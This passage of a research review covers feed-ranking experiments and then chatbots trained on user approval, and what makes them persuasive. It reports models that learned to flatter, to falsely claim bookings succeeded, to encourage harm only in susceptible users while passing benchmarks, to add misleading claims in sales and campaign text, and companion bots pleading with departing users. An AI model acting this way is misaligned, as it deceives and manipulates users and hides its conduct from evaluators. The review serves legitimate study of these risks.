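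Republicans and independents seem to account for the shift, while Democrats' views hardly changed. Neither switch affected party identity or affective polarisation. The conservative direction may also be specific to that platform at that time. The computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi argues in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) that engagement ranking amplifies whatever political content is most engaging, which could lean left elsewhere. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the owner's preferences may matter as well, but their experiment can't separate the two explanations.

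### Changing which posts the ranking favours

A chronological feed changes many things at once. Other experiments kept the ranking and altered one ingredient.

Two of the experiments belonged to the Meta project and ran on Facebook for the same three months. In one, researchers removed all reshared posts from people's feeds. Users saw less political news and less content from untrustworthy sources, but their polarisation did not change detectably. In the other, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), researchers cut users' exposure to posts from friends, pages and groups on their own political side by about a third. This had no measurable effect on any of the eight attitudes the researchers had chosen in advance. Most of the posts that replaced the missing ones came from politically neutral sources rather than from the other side.

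*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that selected posts by their content, whereas both earlier experiments selected them by how they had arrived or who had sent them. *Science* published it in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who used X installed a browser extension that intercepted their "For You" feed. A language model scored each political post on eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile and made up about a tenth of the average feed.

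After three days without changes, the extension reordered the feeds for a week. In one experiment it pushed hostile posts far down, which cut exposure by 91% compared with a control group. In a parallel experiment it inserted extra hostile posts, which raised exposure by 23%. Participants then rated their warmth toward the opposing party from 0 to 100. Fewer hostile posts raised the rating by 2.1 points, and more hostile posts lowered it by 2.5.

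Piccardi and colleagues equate these shifts with about three years of the long-term rise in American partisan hostility. The comparison can mislead because hostility has risen slowly, and nobody knows whether a shift produced in a week would last. The margins of error are wide, and the smallest plausible effect in either direction is under 0.2 points. While scrolling, people who saw fewer hostile posts reported about 5 points less anger on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more reported about 5 points more. Emotions did not differ significantly in surveys after the experiment.

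About three quarters of the participants noticed no effect on their experience of X. A change in ranking can therefore alter how people feel about their opponents without most of them noticing, and many accounts of manipulation require this kind of covertness. The re-ordering also had no significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts, though a larger study might detect a small decrease.

### Compulsive use and well-being

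Ranking keeps people on a platform longer. That could be good service or exploitation, depending on whether people want to spend the extra time there.

*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) estimates how much use people would rather avoid. It reports a 2020 experiment with roughly 2,000 American adults, covering Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Some participants were paid to cut their use for three weeks, and they still used the apps less after the payments stopped, which is evidence of habit. Others received a tool for setting their own daily limits. Although they weren't rewarded for using it, 89% did, and their use of the apps fell and stayed lower. This suggests that many of them had been spending more time on the apps than they wanted.

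Combining these results with an economic model, the three economists attribute 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day, to problems of self-control. The figure varies widely among participants, with 22% below 10 minutes and 32% above an hour.

The estimate covers whole apps, including notifications, messages and friends, and does not isolate the effect of ranking. Other experiments show that ranking increases the time people spend, but nobody has shown that the added minutes are the ones people regret. The difference between added time and regretted time matters for the court cases on addictive design. The economists say that telling an addictive feature from a merely engaging one is a key challenge.

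Giving up Facebook or Instagram altogether slightly improves people's mood. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) compared people who left a platform for the six weeks before the 2020 election with people who left for only the first of those weeks. The longer break improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. The Facebook effect seemed to come from people over 35 and the Instagram effect from women under 25, but this analysis was exploratory.

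Asking people to cut back on social media has helped less. *Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?* (Dolan, 2026) reports on four experiments with more than 870 young adults, in which daily caps of 30 or 60 minutes did not improve mental health, but most people given a cap exceeded it. The experiments therefore show that telling people to use social media less does not help them much, but they are weaker evidence about the effects of actually using it less.

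In the X experiment, switching to or from a ranked feed had no measurable effect on well-being. The evidence that people use feeds more than they want to is therefore considerably stronger than the evidence that ranked feeds make the average adult unhappy.

### Why the results differ

Set side by side, the political results conflict less than their headlines suggest.

| Experiment | Change to the feed | What changed | No detectable change |
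|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook and Instagram, 2020: ranked to chronological | Time spent, mix of posts | Polarisation, political knowledge |
| Kalra | Indian video platform: ranked to random | Time spent, hateful posts seen | Political attitudes |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X, 2023: ranked to chronological | Mix of posts | Views on policy and news, polarisation |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X, 2023: chronological to ranked | Engagement, accounts followed, views on policy and news | Polarisation, party identity |
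| Piccardi and colleagues | X, 2024: fewer or more hostile posts | Warmth toward the other party | Engagement |

Political attitudes did not change when researchers removed the ranking that people were used to, either on X or on Meta's platforms. Views on policy and news shifted only when people started using a ranked feed, which nobody has tested on Facebook or Instagram. If the effect works through the accounts people follow, their views can move back only after they also stop seeing posts from those accounts. Gauthier and colleagues point out that deactivation removes those posts. In the 2020 deactivation experiments, self-reported support for Trump fell among people who left Facebook, although the result missed the significance threshold that the researchers had set in advance.

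Opinions about recent news are also easier to change than long-held loyalties. Gauthier and colleagues changed only the opinions. Piccardi and colleagues did change feelings toward the other party, but by removing nearly all the posts most likely to cause hostility. Facebook's chronological feed was a less targeted change. It reduced incivility but added political and untrustworthy content, and these effects might have cancelled each other out.

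Politics and news make up only a small part of what Facebook users see, whereas about half the posts that participants collected on X were political. The Meta experiments also took place during and just after the last weeks of a presidential campaign, when most people had heard the arguments many times. The research on X took place in 2023, between elections, when the platform had a new owner.

All of these experiments change the feed for a few people and leave it in place for everyone else, a limitation that larger samples can't fix. Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that people who post learn from ranking what will spread, which gradually changes what is available for anyone to read. Milli and co-authors made this point about the Meta study in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content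 on social media*, and their own audit had the same limitation.

Suppose years of ranking have made public debate harsher and lowered everyone's warmth toward their opponents by 5 points, and reading a ranked feed lowers it by 1 more. An experiment that gives some people a chronological feed will find only the 1-point effect, because the 5-point drop is the same in both groups.

Nobody has measured this shared effect, and it could be much smaller than in the example. Kalra's treatment reached a million people, but they were only 0.5% of the platform's users, too few to change video makers' incentives. Measuring the shared effect would require changing the feed for whole communities at once and waiting for the people who post to adapt.

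## How chatbots trained on user approval come to flatter, retain and mislead

Developers also train chatbots on users' reactions, which may teach the chatbots to word their replies to win approval. The best-studied result is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users even when this is inaccurate or against their interests. Researchers have also found models that lie to get good ratings and companion apps that plead with people not to leave.

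### Training on user feedback

Developers collect feedback from paid annotators, who compare answers, and from users, who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They also record whether users keep talking and come back. Williams, Carroll and colleagues point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) that user feedback costs the developer nothing and fits its commercial interests.

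They then train a second model, the reward model, to predict these reactions, and train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Developers usually combine several scores. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and liked by users, and says that the relative weights of these signals shape the finished model.

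Suppose a user asks about leaving a steady job to sell candles, and the chatbot could give either of two answers. The candid answer explains that the plan loses money. It scores 0.8 for quality and 0.4 for predicted approval. The flattering answer praises the user's courage and scores 0.5 and 0.8. If approval makes up 20% of the total, the scores are

candid: 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.72

flattering: 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.56.

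If the developer raises the share of approval to 50%, the scores become 0.60 and 0.65, and training favours flattery even if nobody at the company wants a flattering chatbot. The switch happens at about 43%.

User approval is a poor measure of how helpful an answer is, partly because people like being told they are right. They also tend to rate an answer before seeing its consequences, and they can't penalize errors they don't notice.

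It is less certain how much of the sycophancy in real chatbots comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), because models also learn agreeable habits from ordinary text. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes the earlier evidence as mostly observational. Some kinds of sycophancy grow during RLHF, but researchers often can't tell whether the reward model or the method of optimising against it is responsible.

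### What a model learned from simulated users

Williams and colleagues tested what Llama-3-8B-Instruct would do when trained to get good ratings from users. It is a small open model that its developer had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model directly on the rated conversations over several rounds, without a reward model.

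In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, and rated it well if it supported them. Within a few rounds of training, the model was encouraging drug use, theft and violence. In another, users asked for a booking, but the booking tool returned an error that they couldn't see. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of the trip.

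Few real people would reward a therapist for encouraging violence, so the researchers also ran the therapy setting with only 2% of users doing so. These users' background descriptions included hints that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harm in conversations with them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It still targeted them in a version where it was not told that anyone was gullible.

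Tests that average over many users can easily miss such behaviour. Scores on standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity often barely changed after training, and they showed no difference for the model trained with users of whom 2% were susceptible. Adding safety examples, even when they made up three quarters of the training data, improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harm. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task it stopped the lies, but the model then steered users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

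The experiment's main weakness is that the researchers' instructions determined what the simulated users rewarded. The experiment shows that a model can find and exploit a susceptible minority, but not how many real users would give such ratings, or how often. Williams and colleagues also tried training over conversations of up to ten steps, where the theory of induced preference change predicts more manipulation. They found no significant increase, which they attributed to unstable training.

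### The GPT-4o update

About five months after that paper appeared, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, using training that included thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from real users. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. OpenAI itself said the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

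The update combined several changes, including the new reward signal from users' ratings, fresher data and a different use of memory, the feature that carries information between conversations. Each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. This is the same change of weights as in the candle example. OpenAI did not publish the weights or retrain the model without the user ratings, so outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed.

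OpenAI's checks before release also failed, and none of the tests it used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. Its other automated tests and a small user trial gave good results. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because the trial users liked it. Such a trial is badly suited to detecting sycophancy, because users tend to like a model that has learned to please them.

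OpenAI said the decision to launch was wrong. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems with personality and behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when trial results look good. It also said it would give more weight to long-term user satisfaction and let users choose among several default personalities. Giving more weight to long-term satisfaction should penalise advice that turns out badly, but it may still favour a chatbot that people have come to depend on.

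### Training models to win customers, votes and engagement

A company might also train a model to win over other people on its behalf. El and Zou (2025) simulated this in *Moloch's Bargain* for product pitches, campaign statements and social media posts, using two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model wrote two versions of a message based on a real product description, candidate biography or news article. Twenty simulated customers, voters or readers then chose between them, and the researchers trained the model on the version most of them preferred. In a second method, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of each version.

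With the second method, the trained models beat their untrained versions in 50.5% to 57.5% of comparisons, where 50% would be a tie. A separate model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for problems.

| Problem | Qwen, before and after | Llama, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting the product | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
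| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Encouraging harmful behaviour in posts | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

The paper's best-known figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, is Qwen's increase from 1.7% to 4.8% of social media posts. On the same task, Llama became more engaging and spread less disinformation. Most of the other rates rose, although the models were instructed to stay truthful. For example, one trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description named no material.

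The evidence that success required more deception is weaker than the title suggests. With the simpler training method, Qwen's rate of misrepresentation rose by more than half while its sales hardly changed, so the training itself may cause some of the misrepresentation. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods.

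El and Zou checked one result with real people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. The gain in appeal therefore held for humans, at least for sales. El and Zou did not test whether misleading claims had caused the gain.

### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Companion apps offer chatbots as friends, partners or confidants, and many earn money from advertising, subscriptions or purchases, all of which benefit from longer use. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines what happens when a user says goodbye. Across three sets of chatbot data, people said goodbye in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations, and more often in longer conversations.

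The researchers had GPT-4o play a user on six popular apps, 200 times per app. It said goodbye after four exchanges, and two people classified the app's reply. Replies used an emotional tactic to keep the user 59% of the time on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. None did on Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. The widely quoted average of 37% excludes Flourish. Some replies complained that the user was leaving too soon, while others hinted at a secret or described physically holding the user back.

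To measure the effect, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion bot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The bot replied with either a neutral goodbye or one of five tactics taken from the apps. After the neutral reply, people stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 more messages. When the bot said it wanted to tell them one more thing before they left, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. When it said "I exist solely for you, remember?", they stayed for only 42 seconds. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reported increases of up to fourteenfold, but that multiple is large because the starting point was so low, and even the most effective tactic added less than a minute and a half.

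The extra time did not reflect enjoyment. In a second experiment, the hint about one more thing made people more curious but did not increase their enjoyment, and it worked equally well after 5 minutes of conversation and after 15. Of the people in the first experiment who kept writing, about three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, many of them politely, as they might with a person. However, the participants said goodbye because the researchers told them to, and they had no history with the bot. The experiments can't show whether such tactics build up a habit over months.

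Clingy messages can also drive customers away. People who saw a reply in which the bot grabbed the user by the arm rated their intention to quit the app at 74 out of 100, compared with 46 for a neutral goodbye. The hint about one more thing had no such effect. In Karpas's *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (2026), De Freitas says this is because people are bad at noticing this kind of manipulation. But participants in his study rated the hint as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, so they may have noticed it and not minded much.

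### Design or side effect

The audit of companion apps can't establish whether the companies intended any of this. A developer could have instructed the bot to keep people talking. Training on engagement could also have produced the same replies, because pleading messages tend to get an answer. Or the bot might be imitating clingy characters from fiction, or following a description that another user wrote, since Character.ai offers millions of characters made by its users. These causes would all look the same in the app, so an investigator would need the bot's instructions and the signals used in its training to tell them apart.

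*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) judges designs by whose interests they serve rather than by intent. It uses the term "relationship-based deceptive patterns" for designs that exploit the impulse to care for relationships so that users act in the product's interest rather than their own. The pleading replies fit this definition however they arose.

Intent matters more for responsibility, and it is clearer in the GPT-4o case than in the companion apps. OpenAI described GPT-4o's flattery as a side effect, and reversed it within days. The result for Flourish shows that a companion bot can let users leave without pressing them to stay. A company that knows its bot pleads with departing users and doesn't change this has decided to keep the behaviour, even if nobody designed it.

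### How common sycophancy is

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum in which people asked whether they were in the wrong and the community had judged that they were. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. They also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature. On general requests for advice, human responses endorsed the user's action 39% of the time. The paper reports that the models' rate was 48% higher and describes this as a difference from the human rate, which would put the models at about 87%.

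These percentages exclude replies that took no clear position, so they overstate how often a user would get outright approval. The models included GPT-4o and the Llama 3 family, which newer generations have since replaced, so the figures are a baseline for comparison and don't measure the chatbots people use in late 2026. DarkBench, a broader test, found various manipulative patterns in roughly half of conversations across 14 models, according to *AI Watchdog* (2026).

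People can recognise sycophancy when researchers ask them to look for it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated chatbots on uncritical agreement, fawning and excitement, and scored bots designed to be sycophantic 2.32 standard deviations higher than restrained ones, a very large difference. People may judge differently without such prompting, as Cheng and colleagues' participants often described sycophantic models as "objective" or "fair".

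### What it does to users

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot that the researchers had set up either to endorse what the person had done or to disapprove of it. Those whose chatbot endorsed them rated themselves about 1 point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, which used imagined conflicts. Telling people that the advice came from an AI did not reduce the effects, and neither did a neutral, machine-like tone.

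None of the experiments had a neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. The results therefore show the difference between the effects of being told you are right and being told you are wrong, and some of that difference may come from the critical chatbot making people doubt themselves. The Reddit community had already judged the person to be in the wrong in the imagined conflicts, but there was no such judgment for the real ones, so participants who became more confident that they were right were not necessarily mistaken.

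Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more willing to use the model again. A developer who trains a model on such ratings, or on return visits, would reward the replies that made people less willing to apologise. Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to fix the problem.

Dependence takes longer to study. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) followed people who repeatedly discussed personal dilemmas with a sycophantic chatbot over several weeks. The conversations consistently made participants feel good in the moment, but did not bring the greater intellectual humility or connection to people in their lives that support from other people typically brings.

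*How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) summarises a four-week randomised trial by Fang and colleagues, which found that the assigned type of chatbot use had no significant effect. People who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. Heavy use may cause loneliness, but lonely people may also seek out a chatbot more often. The trial cannot separate these explanations because it did not randomly assign how much people used the chatbot.

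## What makes a conversation with a language model persuasive

A sycophantic chatbot influences people by agreeing with them, but an operator can also instruct a chatbot to change their minds. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on what makes a model good at this, with 76,977 people in the United Kingdom, 19 language models and 707 political issues.

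Participants from a paid online panel rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 and explained their view. A chatbot then argued for a position the researchers had assigned to it, and afterwards participants rated their agreement again. Participants had to take at least two turns and could take up to ten. The average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. The effects below are differences from a control group that had no persuasive conversation. On average, a conversation moved opinions by 9.4 points, and by 15.2 points among people who had disagreed at the start.

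Hackenburg and colleagues compared different models and randomly varied the models' training, instructions and information about the user. The table shows how much each factor added to persuasiveness.

| Factor | Comparison | Added persuasion (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 (GPT-4o), 3.6 (GPT-4.5) |
| Model size | Ten times the computation in training | 1.6 |
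| Developer's post-training | GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.5 |
| Reward model choosing replies | Two open Llama models | 2.3 |
| Reward model choosing replies | Developers' finished models | 0.6 |
| Imitating persuasive conversations | Two open Llama models | 0.3 (could be chance) |
| Instruction to supply information | Instead of a plain instruction to persuade | 2.3 |
| Personalisation | Information about the user, instead of none | 0.4 |

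### Conversation and written text

Reading a 200-word message by GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them 2.9 points more. For GPT-4.5, the message moved opinions by 6.9 points and the conversation by a further 3.6. The short message therefore had about two thirds of the conversation's effect. The remaining third may be due to the amount of argument rather than the interaction, because nine minutes of conversation contain far more argument than 200 words.

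*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025), an earlier study by Argyle, Busby and colleagues, found that a six-turn conversation with GPT-4 was not clearly more persuasive than a single generic message from it. The study tested about 3,700 Americans on immigration or the role of teachers' political views in the classroom, and all versions moved attitudes by roughly 2.5 to 4 points. This result may be compatible with the British experiments, in which conversation increased the effect by about half. Half of a 2.5-point effect is 1.25 points, which is smaller than the 2-point difference the study was designed to detect. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) also found no significant difference between the formats, but it compared only eight single-message conditions with four interactive ones.

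Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from the first experiment a month later. Between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained, so a shift of 9 points would have shrunk to between 3 and 4 points. That is still a lot for nine minutes of text chat.

### Model size and the developer's training

Hackenburg and colleagues measured a model's size by the total computation used to train it before post-training. Across 17 models, each tenfold increase in computation added 1.6 points to the persuasive effect, with an uncertainty range of 1.1 to 2.1. When they gave open models of different sizes the same post-training, the gain was similar, at 1.8 points per tenfold increase.

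Size was a poor predictor of persuasiveness among commercial models, which developers had post-trained in their own undisclosed ways. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for xAI's Grok 3, both of which are probably much larger.

The comparison between two versions of GPT-4o is the most telling. Both are thought to be the same size, but in a direct test the version of March 2025 was 3.5 points more persuasive than the version of August 2024. If size adds 1.59 points per tenfold increase, a developer who wanted to gain 3.5 points from size alone would need

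10^(3.5 ÷ 1.59) ≈ 160 times the computation.

This extrapolates well beyond the models in the study, and nobody outside OpenAI knows which change in training caused the gain in political persuasion. The gain may have been unintended, since OpenAI was updating a general-purpose chatbot. Still, a developer's routine updates can change a model's persuasiveness more than a new generation of hardware would.

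### Picking the most persuasive reply

Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models specifically to persuade, using two methods. In one, they trained open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This made no detectable difference to how persuasive the models were.

The other used a reward model like those that developers train to predict user approval, except that this one predicted changes of opinion. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations in which they knew how far the person's opinion had moved. It learned to predict how persuasive a given reply would be at any point in a discussion. In new conversations, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, and the system sent the one it predicted would be most persuasive.

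This added 2.3 points to an effect of 7.3 for two open Llama models. Hackenburg and colleagues reported in the preprint that the smaller one, Llama 3.1 8B, which can run on a laptop, rose from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

Selection helps most when the drafts differ a lot. Suppose a model's replies move people by 1 point on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 between replies. The best of 12 random draws from a bell curve lies, on average, about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean, so a perfect judge would find a reply worth

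1 + 1.6 × 0.5 = 1.8 points.

If the standard deviation were only 0.1, the best reply would be worth 1.16 points and selection would hardly matter. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that commercial models gained only 0.6 points on average because their developers' training makes them answer more consistently, so the replies the judge chooses from differ less.

The researchers conclude that people with little computing power could build highly persuasive systems and avoid the safeguards on commercial models. But the small Llama relied on a judge, a version of GPT-4o trained through OpenAI's paid service on tens of thousands of conversations with paid participants. Someone copying the method would need a similar judge and similar data, which are much harder to get than a small amount of computing power.

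### What to tell the model

In each conversation, the chatbot followed one of eight instructions. The simplest was just to be as persuasive as it could. Others were to tell stories, to point out that many people already agree, to connect the policy with the user's moral values, or to draw out the user's views at length before arguing (deep canvassing). Another listed all the strategies and let the model choose.

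The most effective instruction was to supply information by leading with strong evidence, looking for facts the user probably didn't know, and building a logical case instead of appealing to emotion. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the plain instruction. The instructions to appeal to moral values and to use deep canvassing both did worse than the plain instruction.

These results go against a common view in political psychology that people resist facts that contradict their side and respond better to appeals to their identity. Hackenburg and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from the failure of the other strategies. Deep canvassing was developed for conversations between people, and listening may be less persuasive when a machine does it.

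### The dispute over personalisation

Two studies found little or no clear gain from tailoring messages to individuals, although many warnings about AI persuasion assume that a model with access to personal data could find the argument that works on each person. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models the person's initial rating and written reasons, trained others on conversations that included personal information, and let the reward model use the same information when choosing replies. The information included age, education, party and political knowledge. Together these methods added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, and no single method added more than 1 point. Argyle and colleagues had earlier found no clear gain from tailored messages.

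Personalisation can help only if people respond differently to the same argument. If the same argument for a new railway works best on both students and pensioners, knowing a person's age doesn't help. The small gain from personalisation suggests that, for most policies, the arguments that persuade one person also persuade others.

However, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, found a much larger gain from personalisation. They had people debate either GPT-4 or another person, and gave some opponents basic personal details about the participant. Their best-known result compares GPT-4 given these details to human debaters without them, so it combines the effect of the details with the effect of replacing a person with a machine. Hackenburg and colleagues isolated the effect of personalisation by comparing the same models with and without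 the information, and their sample was far larger.

The format may also matter. A model in a structured debate has few chances to learn about its opponent, so details supplied in advance could be more useful. In an open conversation, people reveal much of this information themselves, and even a model that starts with none can respond to what they write. The British experiments therefore measure how much supplying personal details in advance adds to a conversation that is already partly tailored. The 0.4-point figure is the better estimate of that added effect, but it does not measure the effect of tailoring as a whole.

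### Information density

Hackenburg and colleagues wanted to find out why some conditions persuaded more than others, so they used GPT-4o to count the fact-checkable claims in more than 91,000 conversations. They call this number information density. GPT-4o's counts agreed closely with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of messages.

Instructions that led models to make more claims also made them more persuasive, by about 0.3 points per additional claim. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when instructed to supply information, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. Across all experimental conditions, information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness, and for 75% among commercial models.

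The researchers assigned the instructions at random, but not the number of claims. An instruction to supply information also changes a chatbot's tone, its choice of topic and how authoritative it sounds, and any of these could account for some of the persuasion. The number of claims correlated strongly with persuasion across instructions, at 0.77, but with only eight instructions the uncertainty interval runs from 0.09 to 0.99.

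The reward model is a useful check. It added 1.15 claims per conversation to the Llama models. At 0.3 points per claim, that should have added

1.15 × 0.3 ≈ 0.35 points,

which is only about 15% of the 2.3 points that the models gained. The rate per claim comes from comparing instructions and may not carry over exactly. Even so, the reward model seems to have found replies that were better in some way that a count of claims misses, perhaps because they answered the user's actual objection.

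An experiment that restricted the amount of text provides stronger support. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that slowing a model's output to a human pace reduced its persuasiveness to human levels, and that the number of claims also predicted which human persuaders did best. The experiment shows that the volume of text matters, but not that the facts in it are what persuade people, because a slower chatbot also supplies less of everything else.

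### Persuasion and accuracy

Another model with access to web search scored each of the 466,769 claims from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100. It rated 81% above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate. But the most persuasive conditions were also among the least accurate.

When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to supply information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. If, for illustration, it made 25 claims per conversation in the first case and 10 in the second, a user would hear about 15 accurate and 10 inaccurate claims instead of 8 and 2. The newer version of GPT-4o was also 12.5 percentage points less accurate than the older one, and choosing replies with the reward model lowered the Llama models' accuracy by 2.2 percentage points.

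Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated how persuasive someone could make a chatbot by combining the best model, training, instruction and use of personal information. The most persuasive combinations moved opinions by 15.9 points on average and by 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. The chatbots made 22.5 claims per conversation in these conditions, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average condition.

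The researchers think the chatbots' false claims were more likely a by-product of making so many claims than the reason they persuaded so well. When they told a large Llama model to use fabricated information, its share of inaccurate claims rose but its persuasiveness did not. Across all conditions, more inaccurate claims were not associated with greater persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. The results of training the Llama models on persuasive conversations also fit this view, because the models became 4.9 percentage points more accurate without becoming less persuasive.

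In the test with fabricated information, the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, which is less than one additional false claim in a conversation with 25 claims. That increase is too small to show how persuasive a model would be if it lied extensively. The comparison across conditions is better evidence, although it too relies on differences that the researchers did not create directly. Accuracy may fall because a model soon runs out of well-documented facts on a narrow issue and fills the gap with claims that merely sound right.

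### Newer models

If falsehoods are a by-product, a more knowledgeable model should be able to persuade without them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, provide some evidence that this has happened. In July 2026 they had 1,500 British adults talk with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. They gave the model the same instruction to supply information and checked its claims by the same method. Of its 12,681 claims, 95.7% scored above 50, and 70% scored 90 or more.

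Support for the chatbot's position rose by 12.6 points among people who received no notice about the chatbot. Telling people that it was trying to persuade them halved the effect. The 12.6-point rise is not directly comparable with the earlier figures, because it is the change from before to after the conversation, without a control group that had no conversation, and because the researchers had picked 60 issues on which people had proved relatively easy to persuade. The study shows that a chatbot can shift opinions considerably while getting most of its facts right, but the researchers tested only one model with one instruction, so they cannot show whether a less accurate version would have persuaded more.

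The trade-off that Hackenburg and colleagues found is therefore probably specific to the models of early 2025. This is good for accuracy, but it also means that fact-checking will catch less of the problem, because the checkers score each claim separately and a one-sided selection of true claims passes.

Later experiments give weaker support to the advice to supply information. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave the same instruction to newer models in two experiments with 19,145 participants. The chatbots argued about raising the US minimum wage or about lower tuition fees for immigrants without legal status. The table shows the increase, in percentage points, in the share of people who took the chatbot's side. The first four rows come from August 2025 and the others from November.

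| Model | Plain instruction | Instruction to supply information |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 | 19.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 | 18.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 |
| Grok 4 | 14.8 | 15.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the instruction helps Claude and Grok and harms GPT. The evidence is stronger for the harm to GPT. In the first experiment, the margin of error on each difference was roughly 3 points, so the small gains for Claude, Gemini and Grok could be due to chance, but GPT-4.1's loss of 4.4 points probably was not. The second experiment was less precise, but GPT-5's loss of 9.4 points was again by far the largest difference. Averaged over all the models, the instruction had no benefit.

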